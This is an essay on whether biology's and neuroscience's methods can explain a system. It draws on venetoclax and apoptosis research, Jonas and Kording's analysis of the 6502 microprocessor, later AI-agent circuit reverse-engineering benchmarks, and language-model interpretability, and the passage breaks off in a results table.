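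The mutation explains only some of the relapses. Eight of the 15 patients didn't have it. Even in those who did, Blombery said in remarks OncLive reported, it never appeared in more than 75 per cent of the leukaemia cells, so the rest must have resisted the drug in some other way. *Promises and pitfalls of targeted agents in chronic lymphocytic leukemia* describes the mechanisms of resistance as incompletely understood. One possible mechanism is that the cells rely on other protective proteins. In laboratory experiments, signals like those in the lymph nodes raised the levels of MCL-1, BCL-XL and a related protein, and the cells became resistant to venetoclax.

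Lazebnik's prediction fits this case better. When the fault lies in the relative amounts of several proteins, a drug against one of them isn't enough, and researchers can't yet say which amounts matter in which patient. They have therefore combined venetoclax with drugs that may cut off the signals from the lymph nodes. These combinations have had higher response rates than venetoclax alone, although the figures come from separate trials with different patients.

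### Targets that disappointed

Many tumours overproduce BCL-XL or MCL-1, so these proteins looked like equally good targets. Croce and colleagues report that chemists made potent drugs against both. The selective BCL-XL drugs damaged the heart so quickly and severely that their development stopped. Several MCL-1 drugs reached patients, but heart damage limited their dose too. Because the MCL-1 drugs differ in structure, the damage probably comes from blocking MCL-1 rather than from a side reaction of any one compound.

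Researchers had reason to expect this from lesion experiments. When they deleted the MCL-1 gene in particular tissues of mice, they found that adult heart muscle needs it. The radio metaphor omits this problem, because a repairman who replaces a part affects one radio, whereas a drug reaches the same protein in every organ. Disabling a component of a neural network to remove one behaviour carries a similar risk if the network also uses it for something else. Croce and colleagues describe attempts to avoid the problem in patients, such as attaching a BCL-XL drug to an antibody that carries it to the tumour. One of these has recently entered trials.

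Caspases, protein-cutting enzymes active in dying cells, were disappointing for a different reason. In the nematode, a cell is doomed once its caspases switch on, and researchers assumed for some time that the same was true in mammals. If so, blocking caspases should have rescued cells in degenerative diseases. But mice without a key caspase, or without the protein that activates it, had no surplus of white blood cells, while mice with extra BCL-2, or without both BAX and BAK, had about five times the normal number. A mammalian cell usually can't be saved once its mitochondria have enough holes in them, which happens before the caspases matter. Croce and colleagues conclude that preventing unwanted cell death requires drugs against BAX and BAK.

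Experiments in the worm had helped researchers find the parts but led them to the wrong conclusion on this point, which lesions in mice later corrected. An investigator who showed only that caspases are active in dying cells would have been right about that but would have recommended the wrong drug.

### The formal languages and what they added

Biologists now have formal languages that together come close to what Lazebnik requested. The Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), already available in 2002, is a file format that lets researchers move quantitative models from one program to another. The Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) standardizes the symbols for drawing pathways, so that an arrow means the same thing in everybody's diagram. In 2008 researchers at Harvard presented Little b, a programming language meant to describe cells much as a biologist would. Until then most modellers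 had started each project from scratch, and Little b was supposed to let them reuse one another's work. Researchers still have to measure the rates and concentrations that go into the models.

The most ambitious models aim to simulate an entire cell. Researchers published one of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* in 2012, and from 2022 they published others of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of 493 genes. An earlier model of this minimal cell covered only its metabolism, the chemical reactions that keep it alive. The model matched experimental results fairly well overall, and the comparison drew attention to 30 genes, about 6 per cent of the total, that the cell can't live without but whose function was unknown. This supports Lazebnik's argument that a formal description helps biologists see what they still have to find out, though they couldn't learn from the model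 what the 30 genes do.

American Scientist's *Imitation of Life* argues that simulating life is in some respects harder than synthesising it. It recounts how, in 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute read the genome of one mycoplasma into a computer, added a few edits as a watermark, and made the DNA chemically. They put it into cells of another species, which then grew and reproduced under its direction. This fits Kamoun's view that biologists can work as programmers without understanding the hardware. But the team copied nearly all of the genome, so their success doesn't show that they knew how to write a new one.

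Cardelli (2009), a computer scientist, by contrast used the software comparison to criticise deleting every gene in turn to see what happens. *Can a Systems Biologist Fix a Tamagotchi?* replaces the radio with an electronic pet, a toy whose behaviour depends on a program. Cardelli accepts that disabling a gene can be informative, but points out that no software engineer has seriously proposed studying a program by removing each instruction in turn. Removing instructions in pairs or triplets might teach slightly more, but there are far too many combinations to try, as there were with the radio's components, and even the minimal cell has 121,278 pairs of genes.

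Cardelli is right about blind deletion, but the Bcl-2 researchers chose to remove BAX and BAK together because the two genes are related and have similar functions, so they didn't need to try the other pairs. Evolution leaves many such families of similar genes in an organism, and biologists can use them to choose experiments, a method the radio metaphor leaves out.

### What a historical record can show

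Venetoclax shows that biologists can make a useful repair without fully understanding the system. Croce and colleagues say they still don't understand, at the molecular level, how BAX and BAK make holes in the mitochondrial membrane, the step the whole treatment depends on. The drug's designers only needed to know how BCL-2 restrains these proteins and how to stop it.

One success can't show how often the methods succeed. Nobody can calculate a success rate, because people write histories of the drugs that worked and there is no list of every target biologists have pursued since 2002. Part of this success also predates the essay, since researchers had found the gene, its function and the groove by 1996. *Mitochondrial apoptosis and BH3 mimetics* describes the approval as the culmination of 30 years of work in many laboratories. Lazebnik could argue that 30 years was too slow, though his opponents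 could reply that nobody could have done the work faster.

Doctors know that venetoclax adds years to patients' lives because half of the patients in the MURANO trial received a different treatment. The history of apoptosis research has no such comparison group, since no similar group of biologists spent the same 30 years studying apoptosis with an engineer's methods, so it doesn't show which approach is better.

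## The experiment: neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Biologists have no ground truth for a cell, so nobody can say how much they have missed about apoptosis. Jonas and Kording avoided this problem by studying a computer chip. They wanted to escape a circular problem that Jonas describes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Neuroscientists can't test their methods of analysis without large recordings of brains, and they can't tell whether such recordings would be useful without first testing the methods. Many neuroscientists believed their main obstacle was a shortage of data. Jonas and Kording could record everything on the chip and see whether that was enough.

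### The chip and the recordings

The MOS 6502 went on sale in 1975 and powered early home computers such as the Apple I. A nearly identical version ran the Atari Video Computer System, a games console. A group called Visual6502 had already mapped the 6502's wiring. They dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon in 72 tiles through a microscope, and traced the wires and transistors partly with software and partly by hand. Their map contains 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches in which the signal at one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can flow between the other two.

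Because every transistor behaves in a known way, the map was enough to simulate the whole chip, including the voltage on every wire. The simulation could run real games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of one animal. They simulated ten seconds of each. Their program ran about 1,000 of the chip's clock cycles per second, roughly a thousandth of the real speed, which was too slow for anyone to play, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware. The recordings therefore show the games starting up without a player.

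The chip should have been easier to study than a brain. It has one kind of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, and the chip behaves exactly the same way every time it starts from the same state. The experimenters could also alter any part of the simulation.

### What a full answer would contain

Jonas and Kording described the understanding of the processor that they hoped the methods would lead to. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder converts it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals connect two registers, which are small stores holding one byte each, to the arithmetic logic unit. The unit adds the bytes, and the result goes into a register or back to memory. Then the processor fetches the next instruction.

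Each part of this account opens into a more detailed one. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which consists of eight one-bit adders in a chain. A one-bit adder takes two bits, a and b, and a carry c from its neighbour, and produces

sum = a XOR b XOR c

carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)),

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If a and b are both 1 and c is 0, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1, which is how binary notation writes two. Each of these operations is a logic gate, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Someone who knows all this can say what any transistor in the adder is for and predict which sums will come out wrong if it breaks. Electrical engineering students learn it as a matter of course.

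Compared with this account, the experiment's results fell short in three ways. Some would lead an investigator to a false conclusion. Others were true but would be just as true of many devices that work differently. A few were correct parts of the answer, but the analysis didn't connect them to the rest. Jonas and Kording don't sort their results this way, but each kind has a different remedy. An investigator needs a check that could expose a false conclusion, a different question when a result is true but uninformative, and a theory or further experiment to show where an isolated part belongs.

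### Results that suggest something false

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on. They counted a game as broken if the machine failed to draw its first picture.

| Games that failed | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,565 | 45% |
| one | 186 | 5% |
| two | 200 | 6% |
| all three | 1,560 | 44% |

The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the map, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong, but this doesn't affect the argument.

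The 186 transistors that each broke only one game are the interesting ones, because a neuroscientist who found a brain region that an animal needs for one behaviour but not for two others might well name the region after that behaviour. Jonas and Kording joke that the chip may have a Donkey Kong transistor. They call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game. Their 2016 preprint said one might conclude that these transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game, which they changed to "uniquely necessary" in the published version. The published wording is true, at least for drawing the first picture of these three games, but it does not follow that the transistors are uniquely responsible for a game.

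An invented example shows how such a transistor can arise. The 6502 can add numbers in decimal as well as binary. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses decimal addition in its start-up code, and that a transistor T matters only for decimal addition. Suppose also that a programmer later rewrites one game and then another.

| Start-up code | Donkey Kong | Space Invaders | Pitfall | T appears to be |
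|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | fails | runs | runs | a Donkey Kong transistor |
| Donkey Kong rewritten to avoid decimal addition | runs | runs | runs | a spare part |
| Pitfall then rewritten to use it | runs | runs | fails | a Pitfall transistor |

T has the same job in every row. A researcher who could choose the code would discover that job quickly by running one program that only adds in decimal and another that only adds in binary. Watching only the three games gives no way to separate the transistor's function from the programmers' habits. More games would help somewhat, since a transistor that seemed specific to one game out of three would often turn out to matter for several out of thirty.

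It would be a similar mistake to conclude that the 1,565 apparently harmless transistors are unnecessary. The test shows only that each game could reach its first picture with any one of them forced on, and a game might need that transistor to work normally a second later. Forcing a transistor on is also only one way to damage it. A transistor that is normally on throughout the start-up will pass this test even if the chip would fail without it.

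Jonas and Kording then looked for tuning. They treated each switch from off to on as a "spike", the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. They counted each transistor's spikes in the 100 time steps before a pixel appeared on the screen and plotted the count against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors responded strongly to brightness, some with a single preferred level and others in a more complicated pattern. In a brain, cells like these would be natural candidates for part of a system that processes brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness.

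Jonas and Kording suspected that the transistors' tuning to pixel brightness came from differences between stages of the game. For example, if a program draws a dark sky with one routine and a bright floor with another, every transistor that is busier during the floor routine will seem tuned to bright pixels. Such coincidences were easy to find because each game displays only a few colours and therefore only a few levels of brightness. They used Space Invaders for this analysis because it covered the brightness range most evenly.

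### True results that say little about how the chip computes

Neuroscientists also commonly test whether neurons act together. Jonas and Kording took 64 transistors with close to average activity and checked which were active at the same moments during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the number active at once varied in a way that independent transistors couldn't explain. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong overall coordination in neurons, and have often hoped that it would reveal how the neurons interact.

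The combination is less remarkable than it looks. Suppose that n units each have variance v in their activity and that every pair has the same small correlation r. The variance of the total activity is then

n × v × (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With 64 units and a correlation of only 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the expression in brackets is 4.15, so the variance of the total is about four times what it would be for independent units. Any weak influence that reaches all the units can produce this effect. In a processor, an obvious candidate is the clock signal that keeps the parts in step. The analysis correctly shows that something coordinates the transistors, but it can't distinguish an adder from a decoder.

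An electrode in a brain often picks up the combined signal of many nearby cells, called the local field potential. Jonas and Kording made an equivalent for the chip by averaging the switching of neighbouring transistors in several regions and smoothing the result. The traces looked rather like brain recordings, and each region had its own pattern of oscillations. The strength of the oscillations declined with frequency roughly according to a power law. Some neuroscientists regard such a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself on the border between order and disorder.

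There is no good reason to think a processor does anything of the kind. Jonas and Kording regard the oscillations as by-products of the computation, and admit they had expected much sharper peaks from a device with a regular clock. They knew exactly how the chip worked and still couldn't predict this property. A measurement can be hard to predict, reproducible and similar to a famous finding about brains without helping to explain the computation.

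For the broadest analysis, Jonas and Kording used the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. They arranged it as a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and approximated it as

X ≈ W × H,

where H contains the changing strengths of six underlying signals and W records how much each transistor takes part in each signal. The method is called non-negative matrix factorisation because it doesn't allow negative numbers in W or H, so the signals can add up but never cancel. They chose six signals because that number gave the results that were easiest to interpret.

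Jonas and Kording compared the six components with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew. One component followed the clock, and another followed a second clock signal that is high when the first is low. Both matches are correct, because the 6502 uses a two-phase clock. A third followed the line that indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. Neuroscientists often treat a match like this as evidence that the variable is important to how the brain works.

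The matches depended on knowledge that a neuroscientist would lack. Six signals and 25 candidates allow 150 comparisons, and Jonas and Kording say that they display particularly interpretable results. Without the list of candidates, the output would have been six unlabelled curves. Even with the labels, knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain what happens on each tick. Jonas and Kording add that the method could find only linear combinations, could not find a hierarchy, and was applied to a narrow range of the chip's possible activity.

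### Correct pieces that don't join up

Before the chip study, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2014) introduced a method for sorting the parts of a wiring diagram into types. The method assumes that each part has a hidden type and the chance of a connection between two parts depends on their types and the distance between them. A program searches for the types that best account for the actual wiring. The types it found among 950 cells from a mouse's retina agreed moderately well with those anatomists had identified by other means.

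They also applied the method to the region of the 6502 that contains the X, Y and S registers. One of the resulting types consisted of transistors that store information between clock ticks. Two others consisted mostly of transistors in inverters, gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled when the registers exchange data with the bus, a shared set of wires. These are real roles, and listing them would be a good start on explaining how a register works.

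The program produced the groups, but Jonas and Kording identified what the groups did by consulting the original schematics. In 2014, they wrote in their abstract that the method "automatically discovers the structure of a microprocessor". When they reused the result in 2017, they called it superficially impressive and said that it didn't bring anyone close to understanding the processor. They pointed out that the chip has only one type of transistor, so the "types" reflect a mixture of local and more distant wiring. Both descriptions are defensible, because the groups are part of the processor's structure but leave out most of what a student would want to know about it.

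The simulator could not have been built without the wiring data. Visual6502 also had the rule that determines how each element responds to its inputs, which biologists would still lack even with a complete map of a brain.

The last analysis also produced a partial answer, with errors mixed in. Granger causality is a statistical test of whether one record helps to predict another. An analyst first predicts the signal y from its own past and then adds the past of a second signal, x:

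y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + error₁

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + b₁x(t−1) + b₂x(t−2) + … + error₂

A signal x is said to "Granger-cause" a signal y if adding x's history to y's own reliably reduces the error in predicting y. But x need not cause y in the ordinary sense, just as a falling barometer improves predictions of a storm without causing it. Jonas and Kording applied the method to five regions of the microprocessor whose functions they knew, using a version that also accounts for the histories of the other regions.

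The test correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic. In Donkey Kong it also wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicate, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. An investigator without an engineer's knowledge of the chip would have only a diagram of arrows and could not tell which ones were wrong. Even the correct arrows show only that one region affects another, not what passes between them or what the second region does with it.

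### What Jonas and Kording concluded

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal interesting structure but don't describe how the processor handles information at its different levels. They inferred that current approaches in neuroscience may fail to produce real understanding, however much data is available. They believed neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their present approaches. They recommended that neuroscientists test their methods on complex man-made systems before trusting them on brains.

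Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be much more informative if the experimenter controlled exactly which code the processor was running, or could make it repeat a single operation. Better theories would also help. A researcher who already suspected that the chip contained adders could search for them if they understood binary numbers well and could control the inputs and outputs of one small region. Jonas and Kording also hope for analysis methods that look explicitly for a hierarchy or combine data from several processors. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas said that neuroscience should move a little more toward testable theories, but he denied that large datasets are useless.

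In their discussion, Jonas and Kording briefly mention artificial neural networks as another system that people are trying to reverse engineer. They cite early techniques for finding the image that most excites a given part of a network, and they report some progress on networks that classify images but say that more complex networks are still opaque. They conclude that if researchers struggle to understand networks they built and trained themselves, a brain that learns by anything like the same procedure may also be hard to understand. They don't claim that the methods' failures on the chip predict failures on neural networks, and their experiment didn't test this.

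### Limits of the design

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop before publication, some people in the audience said they had thought of the same experiment years earlier, and others told him he was attacking a straw man. Science News also quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who thought the paper expressed something most thoughtful people believed but hadn't said. The experiment's design gives some support to the straw man complaint, even if we leave aside how far a chip resembles a brain.

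Jonas and Kording recorded the state of every transistor at every moment, but only while three games started up with nobody playing, so many of the chip's functions may never have been used. Their conclusion that unlimited data isn't enough therefore applies to unlimited detail about a narrow range of behaviour. They didn't test what the same methods would find in recordings of a chip running thousands of different programs.

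Jonas and Kording also chose not to write their own code for the chip, reasoning that biologists have no comparable control over an animal. A neuroscientist indeed can't program a mouse, but can show it a plain grey screen, then a slightly brighter one, and repeat this for days. Jonas and Kording couldn't change anything about the games they recorded, so their imaginary neuroscientist had less control over the experiment than a real one usually has.

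Jonas and Kording used each method once and didn't follow up the results. Someone who found a transistor tuned to brightness could disable it and check whether the picture became darker, or look for the same tuning in a second game with different colours. If the tuning came from the stages of the game, either test would probably expose the mistake. Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on the naive use of these methods, and Medical Xpress (2017) notes that they didn't try every method available. The results are good evidence that each kind of finding can look convincing and still mislead, but weaker evidence about careful laboratories that spend years checking their methods against one another.

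Jonas and Kording judged the results themselves, without a score. They didn't give them to somebody unfamiliar with the 6502 and ask that person to explain the chip, predict its behaviour or repair it. Their changed view of the wiring analysis shows how much such judgements can shift. The study also had no positive control, a method known to work that they could run on the same data. We therefore can't tell whether the standard methods were unusually poor or whether any method would have failed on these recordings.

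### Later work on the same chip

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the simulator and the three games again to study a narrower question with a measurable answer. They asked whether a method could identify which of two transistors affects the other from their activity alone.

To determine the true causal effects, the researchers perturbed each transistor whose activity pattern was distinct, one at a time, and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. They repeated this in 320 successive periods of the recording. Causal effects were rare, occurring in only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs in the first period.

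They then scored several standard methods by average precision. Each method ranks all pairs from the most to the least likely to be causal. For each truly causal pair, one calculates what share of the pairs ranked at or above it are causal, and the score is the average of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of causal pairs, which was below 0.01 in the first period. On Donkey Kong, Granger causality and simple correlation both scored 0.13, which is much better than guessing, but most of the pairs they ranked highly were not causal.

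The same methods look better on a different score. Correlation ranked a randomly chosen causal pair above a randomly chosen non-causal pair 87 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the earlier figure because non-causal pairs are so common that even a small fraction of them can outnumber all the causal pairs. Reporting only the 87 per cent figure would mislead readers about how far to trust an individual arrow in a diagram.

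For their own method, Wang and Kording trained a neural network on known causal and non-causal pairs from half of the transistors and tested it on the other half. It scored 0.48 on Donkey Kong, and 0.44 and 0.49 on two games it had not been trained on. This large improvement supports the hope for better analysis, but the training required thousands of correct answers from the same chip, and neuroscientists can't yet obtain such answers for a brain. A complete list of which transistors affect which would still not explain what the chip computes.

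The perturbations also revealed a problem with lesion studies that the original experiment couldn't show. Disturbing one transistor at a certain moment changed many others, but disturbing it at two earlier moments changed hardly any. When Wang and Kording disturbed another transistor, nothing else changed, although it is wired to other parts. What a transistor affects depends on what the chip is doing at the time, so neither a wiring diagram nor a single well-timed lesion can determine it.

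### AI agents as reverse engineers

After the original study, Jonas told Communications of the ACM that he hoped to extend the analysis to larger designs such as RISC-V, an open standard for processors. By 2026 other researchers were giving unfamiliar chips, including RISC-V processors, to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run their own programs. These studies supply some of what the original lacked, including hidden, scored tests and investigators who can choose each experiment based on the last one, but they don't repeat the neuroscience methods.

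*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents newly designed circuits to analyse, in most tasks with a specification of what the circuit should do. In one task, the model Claude Opus 5.5 received only the geometric layout of a circuit with about 1,900 gates. It wrote software to extract the wiring, noticed and corrected an error in the extraction, and tested the circuit in simulation. It identified the stages that find the largest input, add up exponentials and scale the result. Together, these stages compute the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into proportions. The agent's description of the circuit matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 clock cycles, and the work took less than ten minutes.

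This is much closer to the answer Jonas and Kording wanted, and it suggests that their microprocessor could be understood. Unlike their imaginary neuroscientist, the agent could use knowledge of how engineers build circuits to look for standard parts, and it could feed the circuit any input. These are the better theory and experiments that Jonas and Kording asked for, although nobody has tested how much each contributed.

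Zhou and colleagues are cautious about what such a success shows. An agent could reproduce every output by copying out the list of gates, so they exclude tasks that copying can solve. Even their other tasks didn't always require understanding. In one, an agent was given a circuit's specification and had to find eight deliberate faults in the circuit. Under one set of instructions, the agent used 33 per cent of its actions to analyse the circuit's structure. Under a shorter set that called the circuit a black box, this fell to 2 per cent, because the agent wrote its own model from the specification and looked for differences between the model's behaviour and the circuit's. It passed in 6 of 9 valid runs with the first instructions and in 3 of 5 with the second. So few runs could reveal only a large difference in pass rates, but they show that an agent can find faults while hardly looking at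 how the circuit works.

A second agent, using a cheaper model from DeepSeek, was also given a specification and had to repair a circuit with eight faults. It fixed all eight in 24 of 34 valid runs, which Lazebnik would have counted as success.

Agents do worse when they can't look inside a circuit. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 18 circuits that they could study only by applying signals to the pins and observing the responses. The agents then had to build a working replacement for each circuit out of logic gates. When they had no description of the circuit's purpose, 12.0 per cent of their attempts passed every hidden test. All of these came from the two strongest of the six models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which succeeded in 12 and 14 of their 36 attempts respectively. Telling the agents what the circuit and its pins were for raised the overall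 figure only to 14.8 per cent.

In one successful case, GPT-6-Astra noticed that an unknown circuit read from memory three addresses ahead of where it was writing. It then held the input constant and found a single nonzero result in every 1,024 samples, as it would if the circuit broke signals of that length into waves. Further experiments uncovered the circuit's unusual rounding rule and what happened when the input paused. Its replacement for the circuit passed all 101 hidden tests. GPT-6-Astra used each observation to choose the next experiment, whereas Jonas and Kording stopped after the first observation with every method.

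The failures are just as relevant to the original study. On a circuit that handles network traffic, all four of GPT-6-Astra's replacements scored above 99 per cent but failed the same two kinds of exchange. In one attempt, the agent ran 26 experiments and saw no mismatch, although an essential signal in its replacement never switched on in the hidden tests. Gou and colleagues found that agents kept confirming ordinary behaviour and rarely set up situations where competing explanations would predict different results.

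They also found almost no relation between how often an agent probed a circuit and how well it reconstructed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which probed most, passed once in 72 attempts. This agrees with Jonas and Kording's claim that more data isn't enough. Jonas and Kording relied on judgement to support that claim, while this study used a score. The successes are somewhat weaker evidence of the agents' ability because the circuits derive from public designs that the models may have seen in training.

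*ProcReverser* (2026) uses agents to infer the internal design of simulated RISC-V processors by running test programs on them. The researchers can reconfigure a processor, for example by changing how it predicts which instruction comes next, and see whether the agents' conclusions change too. A similar check would have strengthened Jonas and Kording's experiment. They could have altered a known part of the 6502, such as the adder, and repeated each analysis. If a method's output stayed the same after the adder changed, the method could not have been describing the adder.

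## Whether a chip is a fair stand-in for a brain or a trained network

A method can fail on a processor and still work on a brain or a trained network, if the systems differ in a way that affects the method. Jonas and Kording agreed that readers should be sceptical about generalising from their chip, but they saw little reason to expect any of their methods to do better on brains. Their critics think they underrated one difference. Engineers design computers in layers, each of which doesn't rely on the internal details of the others, whereas learning adjusts all of a network together.

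### Layers that hide their workings

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski gave an early version of this objection to Science News. He said that many programs can run on one processor, but in the brain "the software is the hardware", and the connections change whenever an animal learns something. Luigi Petrucco, who trained as a neuroscientist, develops the point in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an undated essay with a footnote he added in 2026. He says computers have "abstraction segregation". Each layer, from the transistors up to the game, interacts with its neighbours only through a stable interface, so people can work on one layer and ignore the others. For example, the designers of the 6502 could not have had Donkey Kong in mind, because the chip went on sale six years before the game appeared.

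An invented example shows why tuning curves do badly on such a machine. Suppose a game stores the player's horizontal position in one byte of memory, which is outside the processor. The processor copies this byte into a register when it needs it, then uses the same register for the score, a colour and so on. If the register holds the position for a fraction p of the time, and otherwise holds unrelated numbers with the same average and spread, then

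correlation between register and position = p.

If the register holds the player's position for 5 of every 1,000 instructions, its correlation with that position is 0.005, which would be very hard to detect. The byte in memory that stores the position has a correlation of 1. Jonas and Kording recorded only transistors in the processor, where correlations with the state of the game are weakest. Someone who had recorded the memory would soon have found a "player position cell".

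No such separation constrains a network during training. The training program changes each weight w by

change in w = −η × ∂E/∂w,

where E is the error on the task, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error would rise if w increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Every weight, in every layer, therefore changes according to its effect on the final result. Petrucco suspects that this gradual process, like learning in a brain, ties a system's internal states to the things it deals with. Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, made a related point to The Transmitter: provided a network's architecture is decent, its representations depend much more on the data and the training than on the architecture.

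Petrucco presents his explanation as a guess and asks whether anyone has argued it more rigorously. The formula rewards only a lower error and doesn't require any unit to represent anything in the world, so we need experiments to find out whether units do.

### Whether the methods do better on brains and networks

Petrucco thinks the experiments support him. Neuroscientists have found "Jennifer Aniston neurons", cells in human patients that respond to one particular person. Surgeons can evoke vivid experiences by passing small currents through the brain, and experimenters can erase a specific memory in an animal. Interpretability researchers have found many units and directions in language models that they can label, and can change a model's output predictably by turning these up or down.

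Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, reports a similar impression in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he describes as a rough and speculative note. He used to think artificial networks resembled brains only superficially, but changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives examples of interventions on networks. One group removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating particular units. Another group ablated features in a game-playing network, which then stopped responding to one type of enemy but kept its other skills.

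The game-playing network is the best contrast to the chip, since removing one of its features had an effect that makes sense in terms of the game. Jonas and Kording couldn't have found a transistor like that, because they checked only whether the first picture appeared. Petrucco's comparison is also uneven because it compares the most striking discoveries from several decades of neuroscience with a single study of a chip. The chip had strongly tuned transistors too, and we know their tuning was misleading because we know how the chip works. Tuned cells in a brain are therefore weak evidence that brains differ from chips. Successful stimulation is better evidence, because the experimenter predicts an effect and then produces it.

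Even in brains, a neuron's tuning doesn't always predict what an intervention will do. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment in which neuroscientists recorded nearly all the neurons of a larval zebrafish while it swam against an apparent current. They then used a laser to destroy small groups of cells whose activity followed the animal's movements. Destroying some of these groups made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected. But when they destroyed cells in an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

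Evidence of specialised parts in a language model can also be incomplete. Peterse (2025) reports that when researchers at the Swiss university EPFL disabled what they call a model's language network, the model produced gibberish. One of them, Schrimpf, compared this to a stroke that destroys a patient's language but leaves everything else intact. He thought the model's other abilities would probably survive, but said the team hadn't tested this. Without that test, the disabled part could just as well be needed for those abilities too, like the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped all three games.

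### Why an easier system can be harder for these methods

Jonas and Kording argued that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should have made their analysis easier. The chip's transistors are identical and noise-free, and it has a clearer architecture and far fewer modules than a brain. They thought it was closer in size and specialisation to a nematode worm than to a mouse. They also doubted that brains are as neatly divided as people assume, since even one small area of the visual cortex contains many kinds of cells.

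These are good reasons to expect that a chip is easier to understand, but they don't show that tuning curves should work better on it. An adder does the same job whatever the numbers stand for, so a teacher can explain it without mentioning any game. For the same reason, the adder's activity has no fixed relation to what happens in a game. This makes the chip hard to understand for someone who looks for parts that match the picture, even though it is easy for someone who knows to look for adders. The chip can therefore be simpler, as Jonas and Kording argue, and still be a poor test of these particular methods, as their critics argue.

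### Whether language models contain general-purpose parts

The chip would be a better stand-in for a language model if the model, like the chip, had parts that do a general job on whatever content arrives. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's architecture to a processor, its weights to a program and its activations to the contents of memory. On this comparison, recording activations amounts to recording memory, where the player's position was easy to find. Tuning curves might then work on a network even though they failed on the chip.

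But a language model also takes instructions from its prompt, and then the prompt looks more like the program and the weights more like the processor. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that a model can work this way. They used a simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string according to a rule, and moves along by one. With 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, this computer can carry out any computation. They found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model follow every rule correctly, so the model could run any program written into its text.

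They then did the same with networks whose weights were random, training only a translation between the computer's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. A model's ability to act as a processor therefore doesn't show what it learned in training or how it works on ordinary prompts.

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied what training produces when symbols have no fixed meaning. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of facts such as "kb = i", each giving the result of combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a well-behaved rule for combining its members, such as the hours on a clock with addition. They reassigned the letters at random for every string, so k might stand for 3 o'clock in one and 7 o'clock in the next.

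Earlier networks that learned arithmetic with fixed symbols encoded the numbers as waves. The networks that Todd and colleagues trained instead learned procedures that work for any assignment of letters. These procedures depended heavily on one attention head, a component that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. The researchers took this head's activations from a string where the answer could be copied and patched them into a string where it couldn't. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. More than 97 per cent of the time, the head promoted the letter it was attending to, even when that letter was wrong. In this respect it resembles a processor's instruction for moving a byte, which works the same way whatever the byte represents.

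Because the letters had no lasting meaning, these networks could hardly have learned anything else. A large model trained on ordinary text has more options. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave the model Llama-70B lists of items followed by a question, such as which item is a fruit. A small set of attention heads focused on the items that fitted the question. Each head has a "query", a pattern of activity that determines which earlier words it attends to. The researchers saved these heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle.

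They counted how often the model then chose the item that matched the inserted question. They had found the heads using object types and also tested them on other questions.

| What the question asked about | Model followed the inserted question |
|---|---|
| type of object | 86% |
| a person's profession | 84% |
| the country a landmark is in | 58% |
| a person's nationality | 50% |
| words that rhyme | 4% |

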